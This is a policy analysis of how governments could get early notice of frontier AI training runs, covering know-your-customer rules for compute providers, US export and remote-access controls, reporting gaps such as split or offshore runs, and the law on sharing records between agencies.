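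A know-your-customer duty requires a provider to verify and record who its customers are, and sometimes what they use the service for. Banks have had such duties for years, mainly to prevent money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government extend such duties to companies that sell large amounts of AI computing. At the time, American cloud providers did not have to check a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips.

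Their scheme has four parts. The government would set and regularly review a threshold measured in total operations, which providers could calculate from the chip-hours they bill. Providers above the threshold would gather information about customers, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a "high-risk" profile. The Commerce Department would build up the staff to run the scheme. American diplomats would try to persuade other countries to adopt something similar, so that customers couldn't avoid it by moving to a foreign provider.

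Egan and Heim preferred this to a ban on Chinese companies' use of American cloud services. An exported chip is hard to take back or control, whereas a cloud provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets, track the total and cut off access at any time. A ban might also push Chinese customers towards other suppliers that the United States can't observe.

The scheme is more practical because few customers are above the threshold. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on risky clients and their hidden owners, and a provider could do the same for twenty customers, though hardly for a million. Such reports are also the best answer to the objection that customers can fake their names and addresses.

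The proposal has two weaknesses as a source of early notice. A provider would report only customers that matched a risk profile, so it might never report a respectable American developer with a very capable model. And if the threshold counted operations already performed, the report would come after most of the training was done. Both weaknesses are easy to correct. Providers could report every customer above the threshold, and they could count the operations that a reservation makes possible. Heim and colleagues later recommended extending identity checks to domestic developers, partly so that officials could compare the providers' records with the developers' own reports.

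### The American cloud rule that stalled

The US government took up part of this idea in January 2024. According to Rapa and Evans in *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*, Commerce wanted to stop foreigners from using American cloud services for cyber attacks. American providers and their foreign resellers would each have had to run a customer identification programme. The National Law Review reports that they would have collected foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. They would also have identified each customer's "beneficial owners", the people who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it.

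A second part concerned training. Executive Order 14110 had told Commerce to require providers to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a very large model, with an initial threshold of 10^26 operations. This requirement would have complemented the reporting duty Commerce proposed for American developers later that year. Because the rule covered resellers, it would have combined the two halves of the information in the last row of the table.

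Critics objected mostly to the first part, which applied to every foreign customer, however small. They argued that it would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and make American providers less competitive. A rule limited to customers with thousands of accelerators would have avoided most of these objections.

Commerce had not made the rule final when Executive Order 14110 was revoked in January 2025, and the rule is probably still a proposal. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports on training, which are the part of the rule most useful for early notice. It didn't affect the customer identification part, which is based on an order Trump signed in January 2021.

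The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, another short-lived attempt, set worldwide limits on exports of AI chips and certain model weights. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) says that, under the rule, cloud providers should in some cases ask customers whether they intend to export the models they train. To answer, a customer would have had to reveal that it was training a model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

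Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the administration has still applied many of the rule's know-your-customer requirements, country by country or case by case. A January 2026 rule on chip exports goes further for the licences it covers. According to the Federal Register, the applicant must list remote users who are located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent company is located there. The company receiving the chips must also check its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

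### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced American chip could legally rent one in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network fell outside export controls, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, was suspected of selling this kind of remote access to Chinese companies.

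BIS changed its position with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters, or ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

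"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. With equipment like Colossus 2's, the threshold corresponds to about 0.65 MW. At 40% utilisation, a customer using 760 H100s would need more than six months to perform 10^25 operations and over five years to perform 10^26. The rule therefore covers customers well below the scale of a frontier developer.

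Operators must add up capacity across "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work as one system. A Chinese customer with 500 H100s in Johor and 400 at a linked site in Bangkok would be over the threshold. An operator that bought chips to serve local banks would also need a licence if it later rented them to a Chinese developer. Operators that were already supplying such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get one.

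The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires operators to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. An operator needs to know how much computing power each customer receives and where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Because the rule covers indirect access, the operator also needs to know who gets access through a reseller. It can't protect itself by not asking, since "knowledge" in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable.

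One exemption gives operators a reason to ask what kind of work their customers are doing. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, don't need a licence. An operator that relies on this exemption for a Chinese retailer will want evidence that the retailer is using the chips to recommend products and not to train a language model. This is close to the classification problem that Heim and colleagues describe, and operators may now have to solve it for commercial reasons. Apart from this exemption, the rule doesn't distinguish between training a model and running one.

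BIS should learn a good deal from the licence applications, often before the customer gets access, but only about a particular group of customers. If OpenAI rents an entire campus in Australia, its provider has no Chinese user to report. The information also goes to Washington, so the government of Malaysia or Thailand may know less about a data centre on its own territory than American officials do.

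The rule does provide some information about American companies abroad. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. These reports should help BIS see where American companies are adding capacity in those five countries, though they cover chips and not training runs.

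Some details may change, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important subjects for comment. It also calls some of the agency's claims about earlier arrangements "contestable".

### Secrecy and conflicts of interest

Developers have good reasons to object to a provider that studies their work. A competitor who learned the size and timing of a run could work out when to expect a new model and how much the developer is spending on it. Detailed measurements of the chips might reveal something about the model's design or its training data. Customers chose their provider expecting that it wouldn't look inside their jobs, and many would leave one that did.

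The danger is greatest when the provider is also a competitor. Anthropic, for example, rents from both SpaceXAI and Google. A law requiring providers to collect declarations about every large run could give a developer's rivals a schedule of its future models.

Other providers have a reason to underreport. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, so each may profit if its customer's model succeeds. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. When the developer and the provider are the same company, a check by the provider adds no independent evidence. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower protection, outside scrutiny and, for in-house computing, possibly direct inspections.

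Trusted execution environments might eventually reduce the conflict between secrecy and oversight. These are sealed areas, found in many recent chips, where code can run without the provider seeing it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove how much compute a training run took while keeping the model and data hidden. But engineers have done little work on such proofs for training, and in 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that the techniques still needed full testing in commercial use. The same sealed area can also help a customer hide its work from the provider, so a regulator would want the proofs to be available before it relied on them.

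### A duty to pass information up the chain

Billing records and contracts would be enough for a useful reporting duty, without any inspection of customers' code. A government would need five pieces of information about each large reservation:

1. the company that will actually use the chips, and its ultimate parent
2. the sites, the number and model of the chips, and whether a fast network joins them
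3. the start and end dates
4. the user's declared purpose (pre-training, reinforcement learning, serving customers or something else) and, for training, the expected number of operations
5. any other provider or site that will contribute to the same model.

A customer's reservation should trigger reporting. If the government wanted to cover runs of 10^25 operations, it could require a report for any reservation of more than about 3.5 million H100-hours, or the equivalent on other chips. A customer with 20,000 H100s would use that much in about a week. At $2.25 per chip-hour, such a contract is worth around $8 million, which a provider would notice, but the rule would also cover many customers who aren't frontier developers. A threshold ten times higher would reduce the paperwork but miss the more efficient models. With either threshold, the provider would have to add up each customer's reservations,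 because otherwise a customer could avoid reporting by dividing a large reservation into several small ones.

The report should be due before the customer gets access, and any changes should be reported within a few days. A developer that rented chips in March to serve users and decided in June to train on them would have to say so before training began.

The law would also have to bind each company in the chain. A provider can't report a customer's name if its reseller refuses to disclose it, so the law should require resellers to report directly and forbid providers from supplying any reseller that doesn't comply. Colocation operators need a smaller role because they are landlords. They could report their large tenants and those tenants' power use, while the tenants report on the chips.

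To protect secrets, the developer could send its purpose and plans directly to the regulator and receive a reference number. It would give only that number to the reseller or provider, which would attach it to its report of the chips and dates. The regulator could then match the two submissions without SpaceXAI learning what Anthropic intended to train. Heim and colleagues similarly suggest that providers could refuse to supply computing for a large run until the developer proves it has notified the government. The law should also bar providers from using the reports for any other purpose.

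After the job starts, the provider could compare the declaration with its records of chips, hours, power and traffic. If a customer said it was serving users but the machines it rented sent almost no data to the outside world, the provider could ask for an explanation and tell the regulator if the answer made no sense. The provider would need to keep its records for several years, in case officials discovered an undeclared model later.

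If a developer owns its site, the regulator would have to do the checking itself. It could compare the developer's declaration with the chip manufacturer's delivery records and the site's power use, and send inspectors to look at the scheduling records, which list the jobs that ran on each machine.

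## Which training runs would these laws miss?

A duty on cloud providers to report large reservations works best when one developer trains one model at one site in one country. Infrastructure laws can miss runs when a developer uses several sites or providers, rents through a subsidiary, or trains in a country that doesn't require reporting. They can also miss runs on private clusters that Australia's proposed register would exclude. Companies often make these arrangements for ordinary business reasons, so a remedy shouldn't depend on proving that anyone meant to hide a run.

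### Work divided into parts below a threshold

Most infrastructure laws apply their thresholds to each facility separately. Suppose a company owns five 8 MW sites in different British towns and uses them only for its own research. Each is below the British Bill's 10 MW threshold for enterprise data centres, so the company wouldn't have to notify Ofcom of any of them. Together they have 40 MW of capacity. With the same equipment as Colossus 2, running at 40% utilisation, they could perform 10^26 operations in about a month if the connections between them were fast enough.

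A developer could also avoid being reported by splitting its chip rentals among providers. If providers had to report reservations above 3.5 million H100-hours, a developer could rent 1.5 million from each of three providers, or 4.5 million in total, without triggering a report. Each provider would have obeyed the law without knowing about the other two rentals.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call the deliberate version of this "compute structuring". In banking, structuring means splitting payments to keep each one below a reporting limit. The remedy is to add related capacity together, which a law can do in four ways:

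- by campus, as the British Bill and the Australian proposal do to some extent
- by network, as the US remote-access rule does for "linked" data centres
- by company, counting everything that one group owns or rents
- by model, counting all the compute that goes into it, as the EU's AI Act does.

Adding by campus would miss the sites in the five British towns. Adding by network would include them if they worked as one system. Sastry and colleagues also define a cluster this way, however far apart its parts are. Adding by model is the most reliable because dividing the work doesn't change the total, but it depends on the developer reporting honestly, so officials need the other totals to check the developer's figure.

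Only a regulator that receives reports from every provider can add up a customer's reservations across all of them. For this to work, providers would have to report reservations smaller than those the government cares about. With a reporting threshold of 350,000 H100-hours, worth about $800,000, the regulator would see all three contracts in the example, along with many irrelevant ones. Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that divided runs would be hard to detect unless providers shared information, and that work on customer checks was progressing too slowly. Reporting to a regulator would at least spare providers from showing their customer lists to competitors.

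### How far apart can the parts be?

Distant sites matter to a regulator only if developers can train one model across them. The usual method gives each site a copy of the model and a different share of the training data. Each site calculates how its copy should change, then the sites combine their results and update every copy. In conventional training, the sites combine results after every batch of data, which requires very fast connections. Newer "low-communication" methods let each site train on many batches alone before it shares a compressed result.

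Four groups, including the chip company NVIDIA, have published useful results. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's training, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents Google's results, and *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained over the internet on volunteers' and companies' computers.

| Trained by | Location of the chips | Scale | Reported loss |
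|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Several buildings in one region | More than 100,000 GPUs | No figure, but "high GPU utilization" |
| NVIDIA | Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart | 3,072 GPUs; 340 billion parameters | Less than 4% of training speed |
| Google | Four US regions | 12 billion parameters | Average test score of 64.1%, against 64.4% with conventional training, in experiments with Gemma 4 models |
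| Covenant AI | Up to 20 contributors at a time, on ordinary internet connections | About 160 GPUs; 72 billion parameters | About 5.5% of the time spent communicating |

Meta's is by far the largest. Li and colleagues don't give its training compute, but they date the method to Llama 4. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* lists the largest Llama 4 model as having 288 billion active parameters (those used to process each token, or word fragment) and more than 30 trillion tokens of training data. At the usual six operations per active parameter per token, training that model took about 5 × 10^25 operations. Meta now wants to link regions more than 200 km apart because no single location can supply enough power for the runs it plans.

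By the same rule, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of the European compute threshold. It performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. A typical contributor had eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together need less than 20 kW, far below the EU's 500 kW reporting threshold.

Communication between sites takes time, and the model also learns less from each operation when sites work alone for longer. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments with DiLoCo, Google's earlier low-communication method, in which going from one group of chips to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. Simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single site to train an equally good model.

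Distributed training is already a practical alternative to one huge campus for companies that have several large sites and their own fibre-optic cables. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network built so that its Fairwater data centres can work on the same training job. Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10 GW run across 23 American sites connected by 4,800 km of cable. It calculated that the distance would add at most five days to a 100-day run and less than 1% to construction costs. But each site would have at least 300 MW, far above the thresholds in the Australian, British and European rules.

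Training a frontier model over the internet on thousands of small machines is not yet practical. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet-based runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest known training run at the time, Grok 4's.

### Subsidiaries and overseas data centres

Some runs are hard to identify because the developer isn't the company named on the contract. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that Singapore-based Megaspeed supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. US officials separately suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

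A register that recorded only the data centre's operator would list a Singaporean company. To find the Chinese users, officials need an end-user rule, which requires the operator to identify the companies using its chips.

Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese AI companies had obtained advanced chips without the necessary licences through their own subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In such a case, the operator could correctly name the user and still give officials only the name of an unfamiliar local company. A beneficial-ownership rule addresses this by requiring that company to disclose who ultimately owns or controls it.

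In guidance issued in May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters already need an American licence to sell advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. The November rule on remote access applies the same test to a data centre's customers, so it combines the two remedies.

For AI oversight, a government would have to ask the same questions about every large customer, including American ones. The November rule instead exempts American companies from some licences in return for monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This exemption makes sense for keeping chips from China, but an American developer's subsidiary could also train a dangerous model.

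Ownership rules may also miss who controls a company, because a company with many small shareholders may have no parent to name, and the person who gives the orders may own few shares. The rules should therefore cover control as well as ownership. Governments also have to keep such rules in force. In September 2025 the US government extended some export restrictions to affiliates of companies on its restricted lists, but it suspended the change within six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs that suspension until 10 January 2027.

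### Training in a country with no duty to report

A national register of data centres stops at the border. If a developer trains in a country without one, its home government may learn nothing from infrastructure law, and the host government may not have asked. Other governments could still hold useful records:

| Government | What it may know |
|---|---|
| The country that exports the chips | Their number, type and destination, and the buyer's parent company |
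| The host country | The building, its owner and its power supply, from permits and grid contracts |
| The cloud provider's home country | The customer and the reservation, if the law requires a report |
| A country where the developer sells its models | A notice about the model, if the law resembles the AI Act |

Suppose American export records show that 40,000 accelerators went to a company in a country with no register. The host government has a planning file for an 80 MW building and the name of its tenant. A third government knows who owns the tenant because it reviewed one of the tenant's investments. The three governments could establish that the site exists, who controls it and roughly how much capacity it has by sharing these records, and they might also work out who uses it.

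Governments that shared information would still not know about a particular training run unless one of them had required the developer or its provider to report it. A common reporting form would make it much easier for officials to match a company or a shipment across countries, because every country would record the user's ultimate parent and the number of chips in the same way.

Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry of AI chips, which would make the export records more systematic. Its coverage would depend on which countries joined. If China stayed out, the registry would probably miss the Huawei chips at the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, and other governments would have to rely on satellite images and intelligence.

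The US government is also pressing host countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. This could lead host governments to collect better records of who uses their data centres, although the US government is asking about Chinese access, not training in general.

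A duty attached to the developer or its market, like the one in the AI Act, works better when a developer moves training to another jurisdiction, but less well when the developer keeps a model for internal use.

### Ordinary choices and deliberate avoidance

Microsoft cites land and power as its reasons for building its second Fairwater site so far from the first. According to Epoch AI, requests in the United States to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process, so a developer has a good commercial reason to build several smaller sites or build abroad. Multinational companies also routinely sign contracts through local subsidiaries.

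Developers may even divide a run among groups of chips within a single site, so that a chip failure doesn't stop the whole run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulated a cluster of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures. The cluster spent 40% of its time on useful work when all the chips had to stay synchronized, and 86% when they were divided into 16 groups that could keep working if other groups failed.

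Companies that divide a training run are usually not trying to avoid reporting. The duty to report should depend on the total computing capacity and who actually uses it, regardless of why the company divided the run, but intent should affect the penalty. A company that misunderstood how to count its sites might get time to correct its report, while one that arranged its contracts mainly to avoid reporting could face a large fine.

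### Which gaps matter for whom?

Thresholds on individual sites hardly matter for the few developers at the frontier. Epoch AI has estimated from images and company disclosures that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta has 636 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 769,000 H100s. Epoch AI lists QTS as the builder, Microsoft as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as a likely user. At 40% utilisation, the site could perform 10^26 operations in about two days. A developer with access to it would have little reason to assemble dozens of small sites.

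The more serious gaps for these developers are private clusters, cloud contracts and sites abroad, because a government may know about the building without knowing who is training there or when. If a developer has campuses in several countries, each government may also see only part of its capacity. End-user reports and shared records would help with both problems, but lower megawatt thresholds would not.

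Thresholds and relocation will matter more for the companies that follow. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. They conclude that overseeing the largest investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". As algorithms improve, a smaller developer could train a model with a dangerous capability using a few modest sites or a short cloud contract, and a register of large campuses would miss the training run.

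Training over the internet could become a problem sooner than the comparison with Grok 4 suggests. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but doubted that they would reach the frontier this decade. However, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations, which is only about 200 times what Covenant-72B used. If growth continued at that rate, an internet run would pass the European threshold of 10^25 in spring 2027. Its organisers would need to attract far more chips than such runs have so far, and the model would probably still be well behind the frontier, because the leading developers also have better algorithms.

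A register of data centres can't solve this problem, since at least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B and any of them could leave at any time. A law could instead require the organiser to report the run. This would be easy for a project like Covenant-72B, whose organisers published their methods and the model. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training network had yet become fully decentralised, but some developers want to build one with no organiser. A government would then have no company to question. It would have to use what it had learned from testing earlier frontier models to prepare its defences before such networks could train equally capable ones.

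## May security regulators use and share this information to oversee AI?

To find the runs that these laws miss, agencies often have to combine their records. A data centre regulator may know who operates a site and an investment reviewer may know who owns it, but the officials who test AI models usually work elsewhere. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, and the EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission. In November 2025 Australia announced an AI Safety Institute inside its industry department.

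Whether these bodies may see the records depends on what each law allows officials to collect and share. Australia strictly limits collection but allows surprisingly broad sharing.

### Australia's wide gateway

Under section 37 of Australia's SOCI Act, Home Affairs can demand information only if it is relevant to a power or duty under the Act. Because the Act exists to manage risks relating to critical infrastructure, an official who demanded a customer's training schedule just to help the AI Safety Institute plan its tests would probably be misusing the power.

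If the department obtained the same schedule for a proper reason, such as checking which customers depended on a campus, the schedule would probably be "protected information". That category includes confidential commercial information and anything whose disclosure could harm national security or the asset. Section 42 lets the department give such information to ministers responsible for national security, defence, industry policy, foreign investment and several other subjects, and to their departments and agencies. The disclosure only has to help the recipients do their own jobs, which needn't involve infrastructure. The AI Safety Institute therefore qualifies as a recipient while it remains in the industry department. The AI regulator that the government announced in November 2026 would also qualify if the industry minister administers it.

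The institute could then use the schedule only for the purpose for which it was shared. If that purpose was to prepare a model evaluation, the institute couldn't pass the schedule to colleagues working on tax breaks for data centres. Unauthorised use or disclosure carries up to two years in prison. Section 42 doesn't list foreign governments as recipients, so the institute couldn't forward the schedule to its British counterpart without the company's consent.

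### Who may receive what

| Law | Who may receive the information | For what purpose | Does an AI institute qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: SOCI Act | Ministers for listed subjects, their departments and agencies; law enforcement; the Australian Signals Directorate | The recipient's own functions | Yes, while it is in the industry department |
| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Regulators under the Bill, other public authorities and government departments | Carrying out functions under the network security rules | Yes, to help a regulator; doubtful for its own work |
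| UK: National Security and Investment Act | British and overseas public authorities | Functions under the Act, protecting national security, and certain legal proceedings | Probably, if the use protects national security |
| US: CFIUS confidentiality rules | Other American agencies and allied governments, if the committee's chair authorises it | National security analysis or action | Possibly, case by case |
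| EU: NIS2 | National authorities, the Commission and ENISA | Applying the directive | Not for general work under the AI Act |

The British entry for the Bill is based on the ICO's *Information Commissioner's Response to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025), which says that regulators could exchange information with public authorities to help carry out functions under the network security rules, subject to safeguards. Ofcom could therefore ask the AI Security Institute what a data hall full of accelerators could do, because the answer would help Ofcom regulate the site's security. The institute would have a weaker case for keeping the site's figures to schedule its own model tests.

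The government's recent amendments could widen that purpose. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes one, tabled on 19 October 2026, that would help the government find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent more of them. This would give regulators a better reason to share incident reports with the institute, but probably not to share a customer's plans for a training run in which nothing had gone wrong.

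The government also intends to limit sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. British officials could then warn Australia about a developer's hidden subsidiary but could not warn Singapore or Malaysia, where such a subsidiary might well be renting chips.

The EU's restriction matters less than it appears to, because the AI Office can question a developer directly under the AI Act and doesn't need NIS2 to learn about a model. But the restriction would stop the Office from comparing the developer's answer with what a cyber security authority knew about the site.

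### Is a training run a national security matter?

Several of these laws allow sharing for national security, so a government could try to solve the problem by calling every frontier training run a national security matter. It could point to the American export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026. The SOCI Act defines national security as Australia's defence, security or international relations, which is easily broad enough to include a model that can attack power stations.

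Nobody can show before training that a model will have such abilities, and a large number of operations isn't by itself evidence of danger.

There is a narrower argument that works better. A data centre that trains a frontier model holds weights that foreign spies would like to steal, and protecting valuable information from theft is an ordinary purpose of a security law. An official could reasonably ask the operator of a registered site:

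- which halls will hold a frontier model's weights
- from what date
- who will have access to them.

Because usable weights exist before training ends, the second answer would give officials a good idea of when the run was due to start. They could lawfully learn about the run while checking its security, but this argument would give them no basis for asking whether the model deceived its testers or for delaying its release.

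### What a government risks by stretching the law

Judges in Britain and Australia tend to defer to ministers on whether a threat to national security exists, but less so on whether Parliament intended a power to be used against that threat. In *Padfield* (1968), the House of Lords held that a minister must use a statutory power to promote the policy and objects of the Act that created it. An operator could rely on this principle to challenge a notice that used an infrastructure law to supervise AI models. The American dispute over the Defense Production Act raised a similar question.

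Even if a government won such a case, it might receive less useful information from companies. Companies must report incidents quickly, often before they fully understand them, and the most helpful reports go beyond what the law requires. An operator that expected an AI regulator to use its report against a major customer would have good reason to send as little as possible.

CIRCIA, the American incident reporting law, prohibits governments, with a narrow exception, from regulating a company using information obtained solely from its incident report. The rule encourages companies to report candidly, but it would prevent an AI regulator from basing enforcement on such a report.

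Customer confidentiality has already come up in the British Parliament. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* records Bradley Thomas, a Conservative MP, asking how data centres could reconcile their confidentiality clauses with rapid reporting. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the first notification required much less than the full one, and that the government would closely monitor how it worked. This answer is reasonable for an outage, but it would be less reassuring to an AI developer whose data centre operator had to disclose the dates of its next training run.

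Parliament could avoid most of this risk by specifying in law which AI bodies may receive which records, and for what purposes. Britain and Australia both have an opportunity to do this, since Britain's Bill is still before Parliament and Australia plans to legislate on large data centres in early 2027. Smith objects to the breadth of the British government's proposed powers over AI companies, but Parliament can at least debate and amend a power that ministers request explicitly.

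### The American free-speech argument

An express law would settle less in the United States because companies could still challenge it under the Constitution. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, 2025) examines what the government could make a cloud provider disclose.

The First Amendment protects a company's right not to speak, but courts are more lenient when the government requires a business to disclose commercial information. Under a test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, the information must be purely factual and uncontroversial, and the requirement must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

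Lu thinks a report of a customer's name, payment details, training dates and amount of compute would probably pass. Providers already collect these facts to run their businesses, and protecting national security is a good enough reason to ask for them.

The Commerce Department's stalled cloud rule went further, because its training reports covered models that could help with malicious cyber activity. To comply, a provider might have to decide what the model was for, which activities were malicious and whether the model could do them, without being able to read encrypted data. Lu argues that this assessment would be subjective, so a court might apply a much stricter test.

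A requirement to break a customer's encryption would be harder still to defend. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, and a provider would have to write code that undermined its own promise of privacy. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a suspect's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never settled the question.

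The Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, leads to much the same division. Customers generally can't expect privacy in billing and usage records they knowingly give to a provider, but they have a much stronger claim to privacy in training data they have encrypted.

A government lawyer could reply that a confidential report to a regulator is unlike a slogan a company must print on its products. American banks have to report transactions they consider suspicious, which also takes judgment, and nobody takes those reports as the banks' public opinions. On this view, even a provider's assessment of a customer's model would be ordinary regulatory paperwork.

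This is a good reply, but a court might reject it. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a California requirement for online businesses to write reports assessing how their services might harm children. The reports were confidential, yet the court held that the state was probably compelling speech. That court's decisions bind federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

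For early notice, the government can mostly avoid the dispute by having providers report large reservations and developers declare their own plans. Both would be stating facts, and neither would have to predict whether the model will be dangerous. A law requiring providers to build software that classifies their customers' work would be riskier, because Lu considers new systems for scrutinising customers' training potentially too burdensome.

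Lu acknowledges that the government can't learn much about danger from objective figures. Officials can still use them to identify which developer to call before a run starts.

### Who would interpret the figures?

British regulators described their staffing to a committee of MPs on 3 February 2026 (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witnesses*, 2026). Ian Hulme said the ICO, whose cloud responsibilities will pass to the Information Commission, had about 15 people on this work and expected to double that number. Those 15 already oversaw around 550 registered companies, or about 37 each, and the Bill would add many more. Natalie Black said Ofcom expected to add tens of people for its new duties. The energy regulator Ofgem had 43 people dedicated to cyber regulation and expected little growth.

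Ofcom already had a telecoms security team, which it planned to expand. About 60% of the team came from the private sector, and Black had begun visiting data centres. But she acknowledged that cyber security specialists were hard to recruit, and Hulme pointed out that the regulators and the companies they regulated were competing for the same people.

When Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, questioned Ofcom's capacity two days later, Narayan replied that the Bill would let regulators recover their costs from industry. Cost recovery should help with salaries, but it can't quickly increase the number of specialists. A good cyber security inspector may also not know whether 20,000 accelerators with a fast network are more likely to be training a model or serving customers.

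Regulators could have little AI work to do, because few customers rent enough chips for a frontier run. Two or three people who understand training could probably check the largest reservations if the reports used a standard form. It would make sense for the AI Security Institute to supply these staff, which is another reason to let it receive the records.

Poorly designed reporting could overwhelm a team of any of these sizes. Dr Mehta, a witness quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fifth sitting) Debate* (2026), warned that companies might over-report incidents if the thresholds were unclear. The trade association techUK said that almost any phishing email could technically be capable of having a significant impact. A few important notices about training could easily get lost among thousands of phishing reports.

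Black told the committee that it was too hard for the regulators to share information with one another and with the National Cyber Security Centre. She and Hulme welcomed the Bill's new sharing provisions. The ICO also wants better technology for managing shared information, and ways to exchange it with departments outside the network security regime.

Australia's Home Affairs department is responsible for infrastructure ranging from ports to hospitals, so AI accelerators are a small part of its work. But the SOCI Act lets the Australian Signals Directorate use protected information for its own functions, and section 42 lets the AI Safety Institute help too. In the United States, the Commerce Department contains both CAISI and the bureau that controls chip exports, which should make it easier to bring the right people together. Australia and the United States may therefore find it harder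 to obtain the figures than to find someone to interpret them.

### A list that spies would want

A complete register of AI sites would be useful to a foreign intelligence service. Outsiders can already find most of the largest campuses, so the more sensitive details are which hall holds a developer's weights, when a training run starts and who has access to the machines. A spy could use these details to choose a target, and a saboteur could time a power cut to interrupt an expensive run.

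Governments can't promise that such a database will stay secret. In June 2024 CISA disclosed that hackers had broken into its chemical security system that January. The system held site security plans and assessments of the sites' vulnerabilities. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken any data but warned companies that the hackers might have had access to it.

The SOCI Act has several protections against leaks by officials. The register isn't public, and staff need written authorisation specifying the kind of information before they can share protected information under section 42. Courts generally can't force anyone to hand over protected information. If the minister has listed a site privately, revealing that it is on the register can be a crime.

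Criminal penalties don't deter a foreign hacker, so security depends more on how much information the government collects and where it is stored. Lu recommends limiting requests to objective figures, and suggests that future chips might report how much computing they did without exposing the customer's data. A simpler precaution, available now, is for one agency to keep the addresses and owners of the sites while another keeps the developers' training dates under reference numbers. A thief who copied either database would have only half of what a saboteur needed. Officials could also delete the exact dates once the run was over.

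## What would these demands cost in diplomacy and investment?

Even a well-protected list of training runs could cause trouble abroad, because almost every company on it would be American. In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, Merchant (2026) counts 73 cutting-edge models released in the United States and China in 2024 and 13 in the rest of the world, and finds that American companies developed every model at the true frontier. An Australian, British or European reporting duty that applied equally to all companies could still fall almost entirely on a few American ones.

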